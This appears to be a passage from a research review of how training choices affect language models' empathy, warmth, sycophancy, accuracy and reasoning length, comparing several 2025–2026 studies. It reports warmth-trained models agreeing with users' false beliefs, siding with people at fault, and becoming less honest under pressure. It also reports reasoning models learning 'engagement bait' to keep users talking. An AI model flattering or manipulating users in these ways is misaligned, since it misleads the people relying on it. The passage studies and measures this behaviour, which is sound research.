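| Model | Intelligence Index | Support rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 1611.8 |
| o3 | 65 | 1587.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 65 | 1471.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 1477.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 1539.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 1495.9 |

o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same index score, but o3's rating was more than 116 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, that means judges would prefer o3's reply about two times in three. GPT-4.1 mini beat both Gemini models despite its much lower index score. Differences in training for conversation could explain such gaps, as the researchers suggest, but they didn't vary the training to test this.

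GPT-5 came first in this ranking, although it had shown little advice restraint in the other study. Both results can be right, because *HEART* told its language-model judges to give credit for moving the conversation forward, for example by "offering a concrete next step", so a model that gives advice too early could still score well. The human raters saw no such instructions, but they were judging how replies to someone else's troubles read. Hippocratic AI also had a commercial interest in the benchmark, which ranked its own model, Polaris 4.0, second. The correlation doesn't include that model.

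The figure of 0.70 may also be out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since rebuilt its index to weight knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally, and the leading models have changed. At least one newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to be an exception, because Mowshowitz finds it far better at hard problems than at judging what users want.

### When users said that GPT had lost its empathy

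When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many called the newer models cold or robotic. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this complaint on GPT-4o and two later reasoning models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 conversations of ten turns, with the user's messages fixed in advance, and ran each one five times per model. A language model then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10, using criteria based on clinical psychology:

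| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were no larger than chance could easily produce (p = 0.115). The estimate is also precise enough to make a substantial loss of empathy unlikely by this measure, which the p-value alone would not show, because a small study can miss a real difference. If the 70 conversations per model are treated as independent, the published averages and spreads give a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to +0.33 for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini.

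The other two scores, for crisis detection and advice safety, did change. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing danger. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, its crisis-detection score never dropped below 7.8, while GPT-4o's was as low as 3.6 in the early turns. But the newer models more often gave advice that they should have left to a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, the advice-safety score fell from 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

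Keeman and Keeman think that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy, because the newer models notice more but sometimes say too much. They didn't ask any users, so this is a guess, but it fits GPT-5's habit of offering unsolicited advice. Safe advice can still be unwelcome, so advice safety is different from advice restraint. Both studies nonetheless found that newer OpenAI models gave advice too readily, and neither found that they had become generally cold.

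However, the test may have missed some real coldness. Its instructions told every model to be "warm, helpful, and honest", and Huang and colleagues had shown how much a single instruction can repair. Many ChatGPT users give no such instruction. The scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences, and they came from the researchers' own assessment product, EmpathyC. Finally, GPT-5-mini is much smaller than the full GPT-5, whose advice restraint had fallen sharply.

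Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran a broader benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, with 48,540 simulated conversations across ten models. They also found that emotional support was a common strength, while helping users learn and decide for themselves was a common weakness. Doing a student's homework and planning the life of someone who wanted to be heard are somewhat similar mistakes, because in both the model does too much for the user.

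### Keeping the reasoning and changing the reward

The studies so far compare finished models, whose developers changed many things at once. Bhaskar and colleagues instead did 40 training runs on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their method keeps the reasoning trace but replaces the correctness check with a reward model. For each model they trained to reason, they trained a second model in the same way without the trace.

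Reasoning models trained with GRPO from six different starting points all beat their non-reasoning counterparts on the average of three chat benchmarks, by 3.3 to 8.2 points. Human raters also preferred the reasoning version of Llama to its non-reasoning counterpart.

The choice of reward model and training prompts affected chat scores more than reasoning did. A reasoning version of Llama averaged 14.8 on the chat benchmarks when trained with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, and 39.0 with a stronger one, Skywork-V2. The average was 35.4 with prompts from real conversations, but 25.5 with a random sample that included many mathematics problems and attempts to get around safety rules. In the matching run with real conversations, reasoning added only 3.3 points.

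Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four reasoning models that other developers had trained mainly on mathematics, and concluded that these models do poorly at chat and creative writing. They compared them with their own models, which had been trained on exactly the kind of preference that chat benchmarks measure. The other developers' ordinary chat models, marked "Instruct" below, are a fairer comparison. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and scores on the other benchmarks range from 0 to 100.

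| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen) | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| OpenThinker2-7B (Qwen) | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 |

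Three of the four mathematics models beat the matching chat model at creative writing, and OpenThinker2 beats it on everything except WildBench, which uses a wide range of real requests. All four score below the chat model on WildBench, which supports the view that accuracy training makes models worse at other tasks. But the weakest, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started from a version of Qwen that already specialised in mathematics, so it may never have been good at conversation.

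SimpleRL-Zoo is the most useful of the four models because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, while the other three learned by imitating reasoning traces. It started from the raw base model, which scored −65.8 on WildBench when Bhaskar and colleagues prompted it to chat. After the training, it scored 4.9. It probably learned to answer the question and then stop, which helps in any conversation. So accuracy training can improve a model's chat when the model has no good tone to lose. A model that already has a good tone may respond differently, which SimpleRL-Zoo doesn't test.

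When Bhaskar and colleagues applied their preference training to OpenThinker2, a model already trained for mathematics, its WildBench score rose only from 15.8 to 21.7. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, reached 46.3 with their full recipe. Starting from the chat model seems to have worked better than retraining the mathematics model, although the two also learned to reason from different examples. The researchers also found that training on chat and mathematics together could improve both.

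In their runs, one of the Llama models also produced longer reasoning traces and answers as it trained, even though no program was checking for correctness. A preference reward alone can therefore make a model wordier. It can also teach other bad habits, since some of the reasoning models learned "engagement bait", or ways of coaxing the user to keep talking.

None of these benchmarks measures empathy, and chat judges may well prefer a reply full of suggestions. A developer who followed this recipe could greatly improve a model's chat score while making the model less empathetic.

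## The case that warmth itself lowers accuracy, and the replies to it

Ibrahim and colleagues argued in *Nature* in April 2026 that training a model to be warmer may also make it less accurate. If they are right, making a cold reasoning model warmer could undo some of the accuracy gains from its reasoning training.

### Five warmer models

The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, creative writing and requests for advice. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound like a close and supportive friend, without changing the facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites and fine-tuned five models on the full set.

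Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model on questions with known answers, before and after training it to be warmer. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA covers medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. Disinfo tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. According to their summary of the study, a warm model asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

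Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. This is a large increase for models that had previously got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong.

The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points, which fits only some models and conditions. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives results for each model, and the table shows how many points of accuracy each one lost. In some conditions the user also mentioned feeling sad, stated a wrong answer as their own belief, or did both.

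| Model | Plain question | Sad | False belief | Sad and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

On average, sadness in the user widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models to 11.9 points, and false beliefs widened it to 11. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. But sadness widened the gap in only three of the five models, and narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

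Llama-8B is the most worrying case for a developer. Its accuracy barely fell on plain questions, so an ordinary test would have missed the 13-point drop with sad users.

### An explanation from human conversation

People often soften hard truths, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other to protect a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that language models, which learn from text people wrote, pick up these habits along with warm wording. Fine-tuning a model to use warmer wording would then strengthen these habits too.

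If, say, strangers corrected mistakes 90% of the time in a model's training text and friends only 60%, a model that learned to write like a friend might correct its users less often, even if it could still answer the same questions correctly when nobody suggested a wrong answer. This would explain why the gap widened when users stated false beliefs. It explains less well why errors also rose on plain trivia questions, where the model has nobody to contradict.

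The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they offer another. People who rate answers for preference training may favour warm answers over correct ones, and fine-tuning may then amplify what the model learned from their ratings.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, offer some evidence that warmth and sycophancy are linked in language models. They used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activations in a chosen direction as it runs. In Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, steering away from sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but it also lowered the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth hardly changed sycophancy, perhaps because it was already so high. Steering on both traits, with a correction for the overlap between the two directions,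 brought warmth back up to 43.0 with sycophancy at 51.5. This suggests the traits are partly separable, at least in this model.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and refused harmful requests about as often. They also scored about the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this explained less than half a point of the 7.43-point effect.

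The most important check was to train three of the models (Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) on cold versions of the same conversations. GPT-4o wrote these by removing reassurance, encouragement and words such as "we". According to the 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4o worked from the warm rewrites, so any facts garbled in them would probably have stayed garbled in the cold data.

The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

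The researchers also asked the original models to be warm through a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), which had smaller and less consistent effects. On plain questions, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points but Llama-70B gained 4.4, so a warm tone doesn't always reduce accuracy.

### The same conversations without added warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the damage comes from distribution shift, a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the test tasks. The fine-tuning data are old ChatGPT conversations, which are rambling and varied, while the tests consist mostly of single factual questions. A model that learns to imitate the conversations may get worse at the tests, whatever their tone.

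To check this, they rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One had the original replies, one had warm rewrites of all of them, and one had replies whose tone suited each request. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on every version. One of the models, which they call DeepSeek-R1, is a small reasoning model distilled from the much larger system of that name.

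Training on the original replies, with no change of tone, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 39% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 82% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by one percentage point. The next table averages results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MedQA and MASK (the honesty benchmark that Disinfo comes from), the same four sources that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
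|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 64.5 | 51.3 | 57.8 |

Training on warm replies hurt average scores no more than training on the original ones, and it hurt DeepSeek-R1's less. If Shi and colleagues had trained only the warm version, they might have blamed warmth for DeepSeek-R1's loss of almost 7 points. Qwen3-8B's average rose only because its MASK score doubled. Its scores on the other three tests fell with either version.

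The comparison has weaknesses. The warm replies had been through an extra round of rewriting, which may have improved them in ways unrelated to warmth. Llama's GSM8K score before fine-tuning is also oddly low. Shi and colleagues report 39%, which matches their score for a prompt that asks for direct, concise answers, but the same model scored 77% when Ibrahim and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. Some of the fall to 25% may therefore reflect how much working the model wrote out rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

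That prompt also tells the model not to use emotional language. Llama's starting scores match its scores with this prompt on ten of the eleven benchmarks, so the researchers probably used the prompt when testing their warm models too. The instruction didn't cancel the training, since warm Llama still scored 4.28 out of 5 for empathy on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, up from 3.47 before, but it may have hidden some of the harm.

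Shi and colleagues also didn't repeat the test in which users state a false belief about a factual question. They measured sycophancy with opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research. The three models sided with the user more than 93% of the time before any fine-tuning, so warmth could not have raised that rate much.

### Whether the cold models answer the objection

The cold models had learned from the same conversations as the warm ones, so distribution shift should have harmed both. The changes in accuracy can be written as

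warm model's change = effect of the conversations + effect of warmth

cold model's change = effect of the conversations + effect of coldness

Subtracting the change in accuracy under cold training from the change under warm training removes the effect of the conversations. On plain questions, Qwen-32B lost 9.7 points with warm training and 1.2 with cold, a difference of 8.5. Llama-70B lost 4.8 with warm training and gained 7.1 with cold, a difference of 11.9. Distribution shift can't explain these differences, so they must come from the change of style.

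The subtraction doesn't show how much of the difference comes from warmth, because cold training may have improved accuracy. The cold replies were direct and concise, which could suit factual tests. If coldness raised Qwen-32B's accuracy by 3 points, for example, then training on the conversations lowered it by 4.2 and warmth lowered it by 5.5. Separating these effects would require a version trained on neutral replies, like the one Shi and colleagues made.

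If warmth did no harm, though, coldness alone would have had to raise accuracy by 8.5 points in Qwen-32B and 11.9 in Llama-70B, which seems unlikely for a change of style. The cold models' results therefore rebut most of the objection for these two models, and GPT-4o's results support the same conclusion. The comparison can't be made for Llama-8B or Mistral-Small, because Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train cold versions of them.

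The results for Llama-8B, the only model in both studies, differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on plain questions, and Shi and colleagues found that training on warm replies lowered accuracy no more than training on the original ones. Accuracy may have fallen further in Shi and colleagues' study because they used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate. The main disagreement is about users who are sad or mistaken.

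### Tone assigned by domain

Shi and colleagues next tried to avoid the mismatch. They collected 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and assigned a tone to each subject:

| Tone | Subjects | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mathematics, logic, law | 39.6% |
| Professional | Medicine, safety | 29.1% |
| Warm | Mental health | 16.7% |
| Firm | Users seeking agreement with a wrong or doubtful claim | 14.6% |

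GPT-4o wrote one set of replies in these tones and another in which every reply was warm. Each cell below gives the score before training, then after all-warm training, then after training in which tone varied by domain.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 39, 38, 41 | 83, 79, 80 | 82, 82, 82 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 74, 74, 71 | 82, 80, 78 | 73, 73, 73 |
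| MASK honesty (%) | 50, 27, 42 | 31, 22, 51 | 68, 55, 62 |
| Answers that resist the user's opinion (%) | 3.7, 3.7, 9.6 | 6.4, 6.4, 7.9 | 4.3, 5.6, 5.6 |
| CounselBench empathy (out of 5) | 3.47, 3.61, 3.57 | 3.95, 3.56, 3.69 | 3.55, 3.64, 3.58 |

Most of the damage disappeared, even when every reply was warm. DeepSeek-R1, which had lost 27 points on GSM8K after training on the original conversations, now lost none. Shi and colleagues plausibly conclude that the mismatch had caused most of the damage. But the new dataset was less than a third as large, and many of its examples came from the training portions of the benchmarks used for testing. Less training, or practice on similar questions, could also have prevented the damage. Shi and colleagues also didn't train a version without a set tone this time.

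MASK is the exception, and its results support Ibrahim and colleagues. It tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, for example when a user asks for an article claiming that the Moon landings were a hoax. All-warm training lowered all three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 points. Models trained with tone varied by domain scored 7 to 29 points higher than the all-warm models. The prompts were the same and GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies, so tone is the most likely reason for the difference. Warmth seems to have made the models more obliging, even when the training data resembled the tests.

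Tone by domain had drawbacks of its own. It lowered Llama's score on a programming test by 11 points and left two of the three models less honest on MASK than before training. The all-warm models also scored higher on nearly all of the separate empathy measures the researchers built.

A developer can also ask for a suitable tone in the prompt. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that asked for warmth on emotional subjects and directness on factual ones. With this prompt, the model scored 74.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 73.2% for a plain prompt and 62.0% for one that asked for warmth everywhere. TriviaQA requires an exact match, so some of the warm answers may have been right but worded differently. However, the model scored lower on CounselBench with this prompt than with the plain one (3.35 compared with 3.67), apparently because it took the instruction to avoid "unnecessary warmth"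 too far.

Llama reacted differently. The prompt that asked for warmth everywhere raised its GSM8K score from 39% to 65% but halved its score on a medical reasoning test. The GSM8K gain may have come from the longer instructions, which perhaps led it to write out its reasoning. No prompt brought sycophancy below 77% in Llama or 89% in GPT-4o-mini.

### Factual questions in emotional wording

Ibrahim and colleagues' most striking result was that warm models did worst with sad users, so Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT, a test of how emotion affects accuracy. They took 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one. This makes eight versions of every question, all with the same correct answer. One mathematics problem about typing speed ends with the user feeling "lost in a dark void".

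They tested Llama and DeepSeek-R1 in three forms each: before fine-tuning, after all-warm training on the task-matched data, and after training with tone by domain. Emotional wording made all six models more honest on MASK, by 5 to 24 points, but lowered medical reasoning accuracy in five of them. The original Llama did worst, falling from 43% to 29%, and sometimes referred the user to crisis services without answering the medical question. Almost all of this fall came from emotional sentences placed after the question, which cut its accuracy to 17%, compared with 42% when they came before it.

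The warm models were not much more sensitive to emotion than the originals. On the four sources that both studies used, emotional wording widened the gap between warm and original models by about 2 points on average for Llama and didn't widen it for DeepSeek-R1. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, sadness had widened the gap for Llama-8B by almost 13 points.

This suggests that warm training on suitable data needn't make a model less accurate with upset users. It doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong, because Shi and colleagues didn't run EMOFACT on the models they had trained on warm ChatGPT conversations. EMOFACT also leaves out users who state a false belief, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest accuracy loss, 27.5 points for Qwen-32B, when users were both sad and mistaken.

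### How far small models can settle the matter

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and warn that their results may not hold for larger ones. Small models are probably the most vulnerable to distribution shift. In the *Nature* study, the smallest model was the only one to lose general knowledge after warmth training. An experiment on small models may therefore overstate how much of the damage comes from the data rather than from tone.

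The *Nature* study covers a wider range of model sizes, but its strongest model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. GPT-4o had the smallest average accuracy loss of the five models across the four conditions in the first table, about 5 points. This might mean that the problem shrinks as models improve, but GPT-4o still lost about 7 points when users stated a false belief.

Some evidence comes from prompting current models, though not from training them. Pulipaka and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a system prompt that put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven more often failed to acknowledge feelings that deserved it. On a smaller set of conversations, two of four models still failed in this way more often when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth. Larger models thus still have trouble changing one quality without affecting the other.

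The same researchers found that 94% of the sycophantic failures they recorded came after the model's first reply. Both fine-tuning studies mainly tested single questions, so they may have underestimated how sycophantic a warm model is in a long conversation.

### Rewarding empathy

Shi and colleagues also used GRPO, rather than fine-tuning on examples, to make Qwen2.5-7B warmer. The reward was mostly for empathy. After 500 steps, the model's CounselBench score had risen from 3.59 to 3.92 and its mathematics score was unchanged. But its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%.

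This looks like the trade-off that Ibrahim and colleagues described, but is weak evidence for it. The researchers did a single run, and MASK has only 125 questions, so the fall in honesty amounts to seven or eight answers. All the training prompts came from emotional conversations, which differ greatly from trivia questions. Distribution shift could have caused the loss, by Shi and colleagues' own argument, and there was no second run with a neutral reward to rule this out.

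Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used better controls. They trained the same model to improve the mood of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers from none to half, then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were to blame for a conflict. They used the community's verdict as the correct answer.

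Before training, the model sided with 34% of people who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, it sided with 34% to 36% in three runs. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised that rate by about 3 points. The average rise was 11 points for people who had asked the model to be honest, only slightly less than the 13 points for those who hadn't.

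The models remained able to tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a standard formula from signal detection theory, in which z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

discrimination = z(share of blameless people endorsed) − z(share of at-fault people endorsed)

The original model endorsed 61% of the people who were blameless and 34% of those at fault, which gives a discrimination score of 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69. A model that endorsed 78% and 53% would have nearly the same score but would be far more lenient. Training with validation-seekers had this kind of effect, making the model more likely to side with people whether or not they were at fault. This fits the idea that a warm model can correct people less often without losing knowledge.

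Zhang and colleagues blame the mix of users, not empathy training itself. Their results support this, but they don't show that a model can become much warmer without losing accuracy, because a standard measure of emotional warmth hardly rose in any of their Qwen models. The models trained without validation-seekers may have stayed honest partly because training changed them so little.

Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained a model with rewards for both warmth and correctness, and both leave this for future work. Shi and colleagues' reward included a judge's opinion of accuracy but no comparison with known correct answers. Zhang and colleagues came closer by adding a penalty for siding with people who were at fault. The first version of the penalty made training collapse. The second stopped the model from siding with these people in one run, worked partly in another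 and failed in a third.

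## Whether shorter reasoning costs accuracy

Length is easier to score than warmth because a program can count tokens. But reasoning models are accurate partly because they write at length, so rewarding short traces could remove reasoning that is necessary for correct answers.

### Why a correctness reward favours long traces

When the reward depends only on correctness, a longer reasoning trace has a higher expected reward if it makes the model even slightly more likely to be right.

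Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, turn this into a theorem. In their simplified picture, solving a problem takes K successful steps. At each point the model can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability p, write something that makes no progress, or stop. If n is the number of successes and T the total number of steps, training maximises

P(n ≥ K) − λ × (average T)

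where λ is the price of a step. A reward for correctness alone sets λ to zero. According to the theorem, no strategy that stops after a finite number of steps on average is then optimal. Any such strategy sometimes stops before it has solved the problem, and a strategy that carried on in those cases would succeed more often.

Suppose a problem needs one successful step and each attempt at it has a 50% chance of working. The chance of success is 50% after one attempt, 75% after two and 87.5% after three, so each extra attempt helps half as much as the one before. If success scores 1 and each attempt subtracts 0.01, the sixth attempt is worth making because it adds about 0.016 to the chance of success, but the seventh is not because it adds only about 0.008.

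The proof assumes that the number of attempts doesn't depend on whether they succeed, so it applies to a model that can't detect when it has solved the problem. A model that could detect this would stop after K/p attempts on average, or two in this example, and would always be right. Writing more wouldn't improve its accuracy, although a correctness reward wouldn't discourage it either. The theorem therefore explains overthinking only to the extent that models fail to detect when they have solved the problem.

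Developers also limit the length of responses during training, and a low limit can reverse the effect. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a correctness reward and a limit of 6,144 tokens. Its average response length in tests fell from 11,078 to 7,767 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. The limit presumably acted as a penalty, because a model that reaches it before answering usually gets no reward. DeepSeek set a limit at least five times as high for R1-Zero, and the model's responses grew longer.

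### How much of a trace the model needs

Zhai and colleagues measured redundancy by cutting correct reasoning traces short after each step and making the model answer at once. If the model first gives the right answer after k of N steps, the redundancy is 1 − k/N. Across four reasoning models, two mathematics benchmarks and 1,880 correct traces, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. It was still between 46% and 85% on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions. On a question about the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 could answer correctly after the first of its 86 steps. In the other 85, it derived the same result in other ways and considered which kind of logarithm the question meant.

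These figures probably overstate the waste. In six of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the typical trace needed only its first step, so the models might have solved many of these problems with hardly any reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the shortened traces instead, redundancy was only 31% to 60%. A correct early answer can also be a lucky guess that the model later abandons and then reaches again.

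In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) used a stricter measure, making Qwen3.5-9B answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning and finding the point after which its answer never changed. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning came after that point, compared with 64% on a broader set.

That point is much harder to spot while the model is still writing. Stopping Qwen3.5-9B once three forced answers in a row agreed lowered its accuracy by up to 9.2 percentage points. Zhai and colleagues used a cruder rule, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps mentioned the same number. This removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before finishing the calculation.

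*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning traces get longer, and in which wrong answers are often longer than right ones. These findings don't show that length causes mistakes, since hard problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

He and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing 64 answers to each question. On questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Even among answers to the same question, a model might write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

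### How a tiny penalty becomes a large one

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe the usual length penalty. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct answer of L tokens earns

1 − γL

where γ is a small number. With γ = 0.000001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.998 and one of 6,000 tokens earns 0.994. Correctness seems to matter far more than length.

GRPO can undo this. If these are the only two answers in the group, their mean is 0.996 and their sample standard deviation is about 0.0028, so their advantages are about +0.71 and −0.71. A group with one right and one wrong answer would get the same advantages. Making γ ten times smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

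Adding one wrong answer to the group changes the advantages to about 0.58, 0.57 and −1.15, so length hardly affects them. The penalty therefore has its full effect only when every answer in the group is right. The model should shorten its answers to problems it has already mastered, but the pressure to do so continues at full strength until it starts making mistakes again.

### Two faults and a remedy

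Peng and colleagues blame two other faults for the loss of accuracy. The first is that wrong answers distort the comparison of lengths. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

(1 − n/G) − γ × (L − n/G × average length of correct answers)

Suppose γ is now 0.0001 and two of four answers are correct, one with 2,000 tokens and the other with 6,000. The formula compares their lengths with 2,000 tokens, which is half their average, so their advantages are 0.5 and 0.1. The longer answer gets very little reinforcement even though it is correct. Comparing them with their true average of 4,000 tokens would give advantages of 0.7 and 0.3.

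The second fault is using the same γ for easy and hard problems. If the only correct answer to a hard problem takes 12,000 tokens, its reward is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. They argue that the same γ is too weak to remove padding on easy problems.

Their remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates the advantages for accuracy and length separately. It compares a correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers, and it reduces the penalty when few answers are correct:

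advantage = accuracy advantage − β × n/G × (length score − average length score of the other correct answers)

The length score lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many standard deviations an answer's length is above or below the average. In the example, the scores are about 0.27 and 0.73. With β = 0.2, the length term is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.46, or about 0.05. It raises the shorter correct answer's advantage and lowers the longer one's. The accuracy advantage is each answer's accuracy score minus the average of the other three, which is 0.67 for the correct answers. The total advantage is therefore 0.71 for the shorter correct answer and 0.62 for the longer one, while the wrong answers get −0.67. Training still strongly reinforces both correct answers.

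The table shows results for DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. AIME25 contains difficult competition problems. The numbers in brackets are average lengths in tokens.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME25 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% (1,700) | 31.1% (8,301) | 72.5% (4,522) |
| Correctness only | 87.2% (1,424) | 30.8% (7,994) | 72.5% (4,182) |
| Usual length penalty | 77.2% (224) | 27.5% (6,437) | 68.3% (2,981) |
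| DDCA | 86.9% (672) | 29.8% (6,109) | 72.2% (3,095) |

DDCA used about a quarter fewer tokens than correctness training and had nearly the same average accuracy. The usual penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where it cut answers to 224 tokens. This seems to fit the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, since every answer in a group is likely to be right on easy problems, but it doesn't fit the claim that a fixed penalty is too weak on them. DDCA doesn't divide the combined reward by its standard deviation, which may be an important reason for its success.

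Adjusting for difficulty seemed to help on hard problems. In a second model of the same size, removing the n/G factor lowered AIME25 accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9%, the model's starting accuracy. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one and a half problems.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) found that a plain length penalty did better in training than every version with a separate limit for each problem. That penalty shortened reasoning by only 6%, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%. Separate limits had seemed likely to help because correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A single limit would have given the model nothing to learn from on about 52% of problems, compared with 1% under separate limits.

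A strong length penalty can make answers longer. He et al. tried one that applied to right and wrong answers alike and rose to a full point at the maximum length. Qwen3-4B's answers shrank at first and then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect the model was losing its ability to carry a solution through to the end.

An alternative, CARE, samples 16 of the model's answers to a question and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It then rewards shorter answers if the shorter half is more accurate, rewards longer answers if the longer half is, and ignores length if the halves are equally accurate. Trained with CARE, Qwen3-4B reached 57.4% accuracy with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens under the correctness reward.

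### What a long correct answer should earn

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, tested how harsh a penalty can be. They kept a record of the shortest correct answer so far to each training problem. A correct answer no more than 10% longer than the record earned 1, a longer correct answer earned less, and a wrong answer earned 0. They then varied the reward for long correct answers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

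| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
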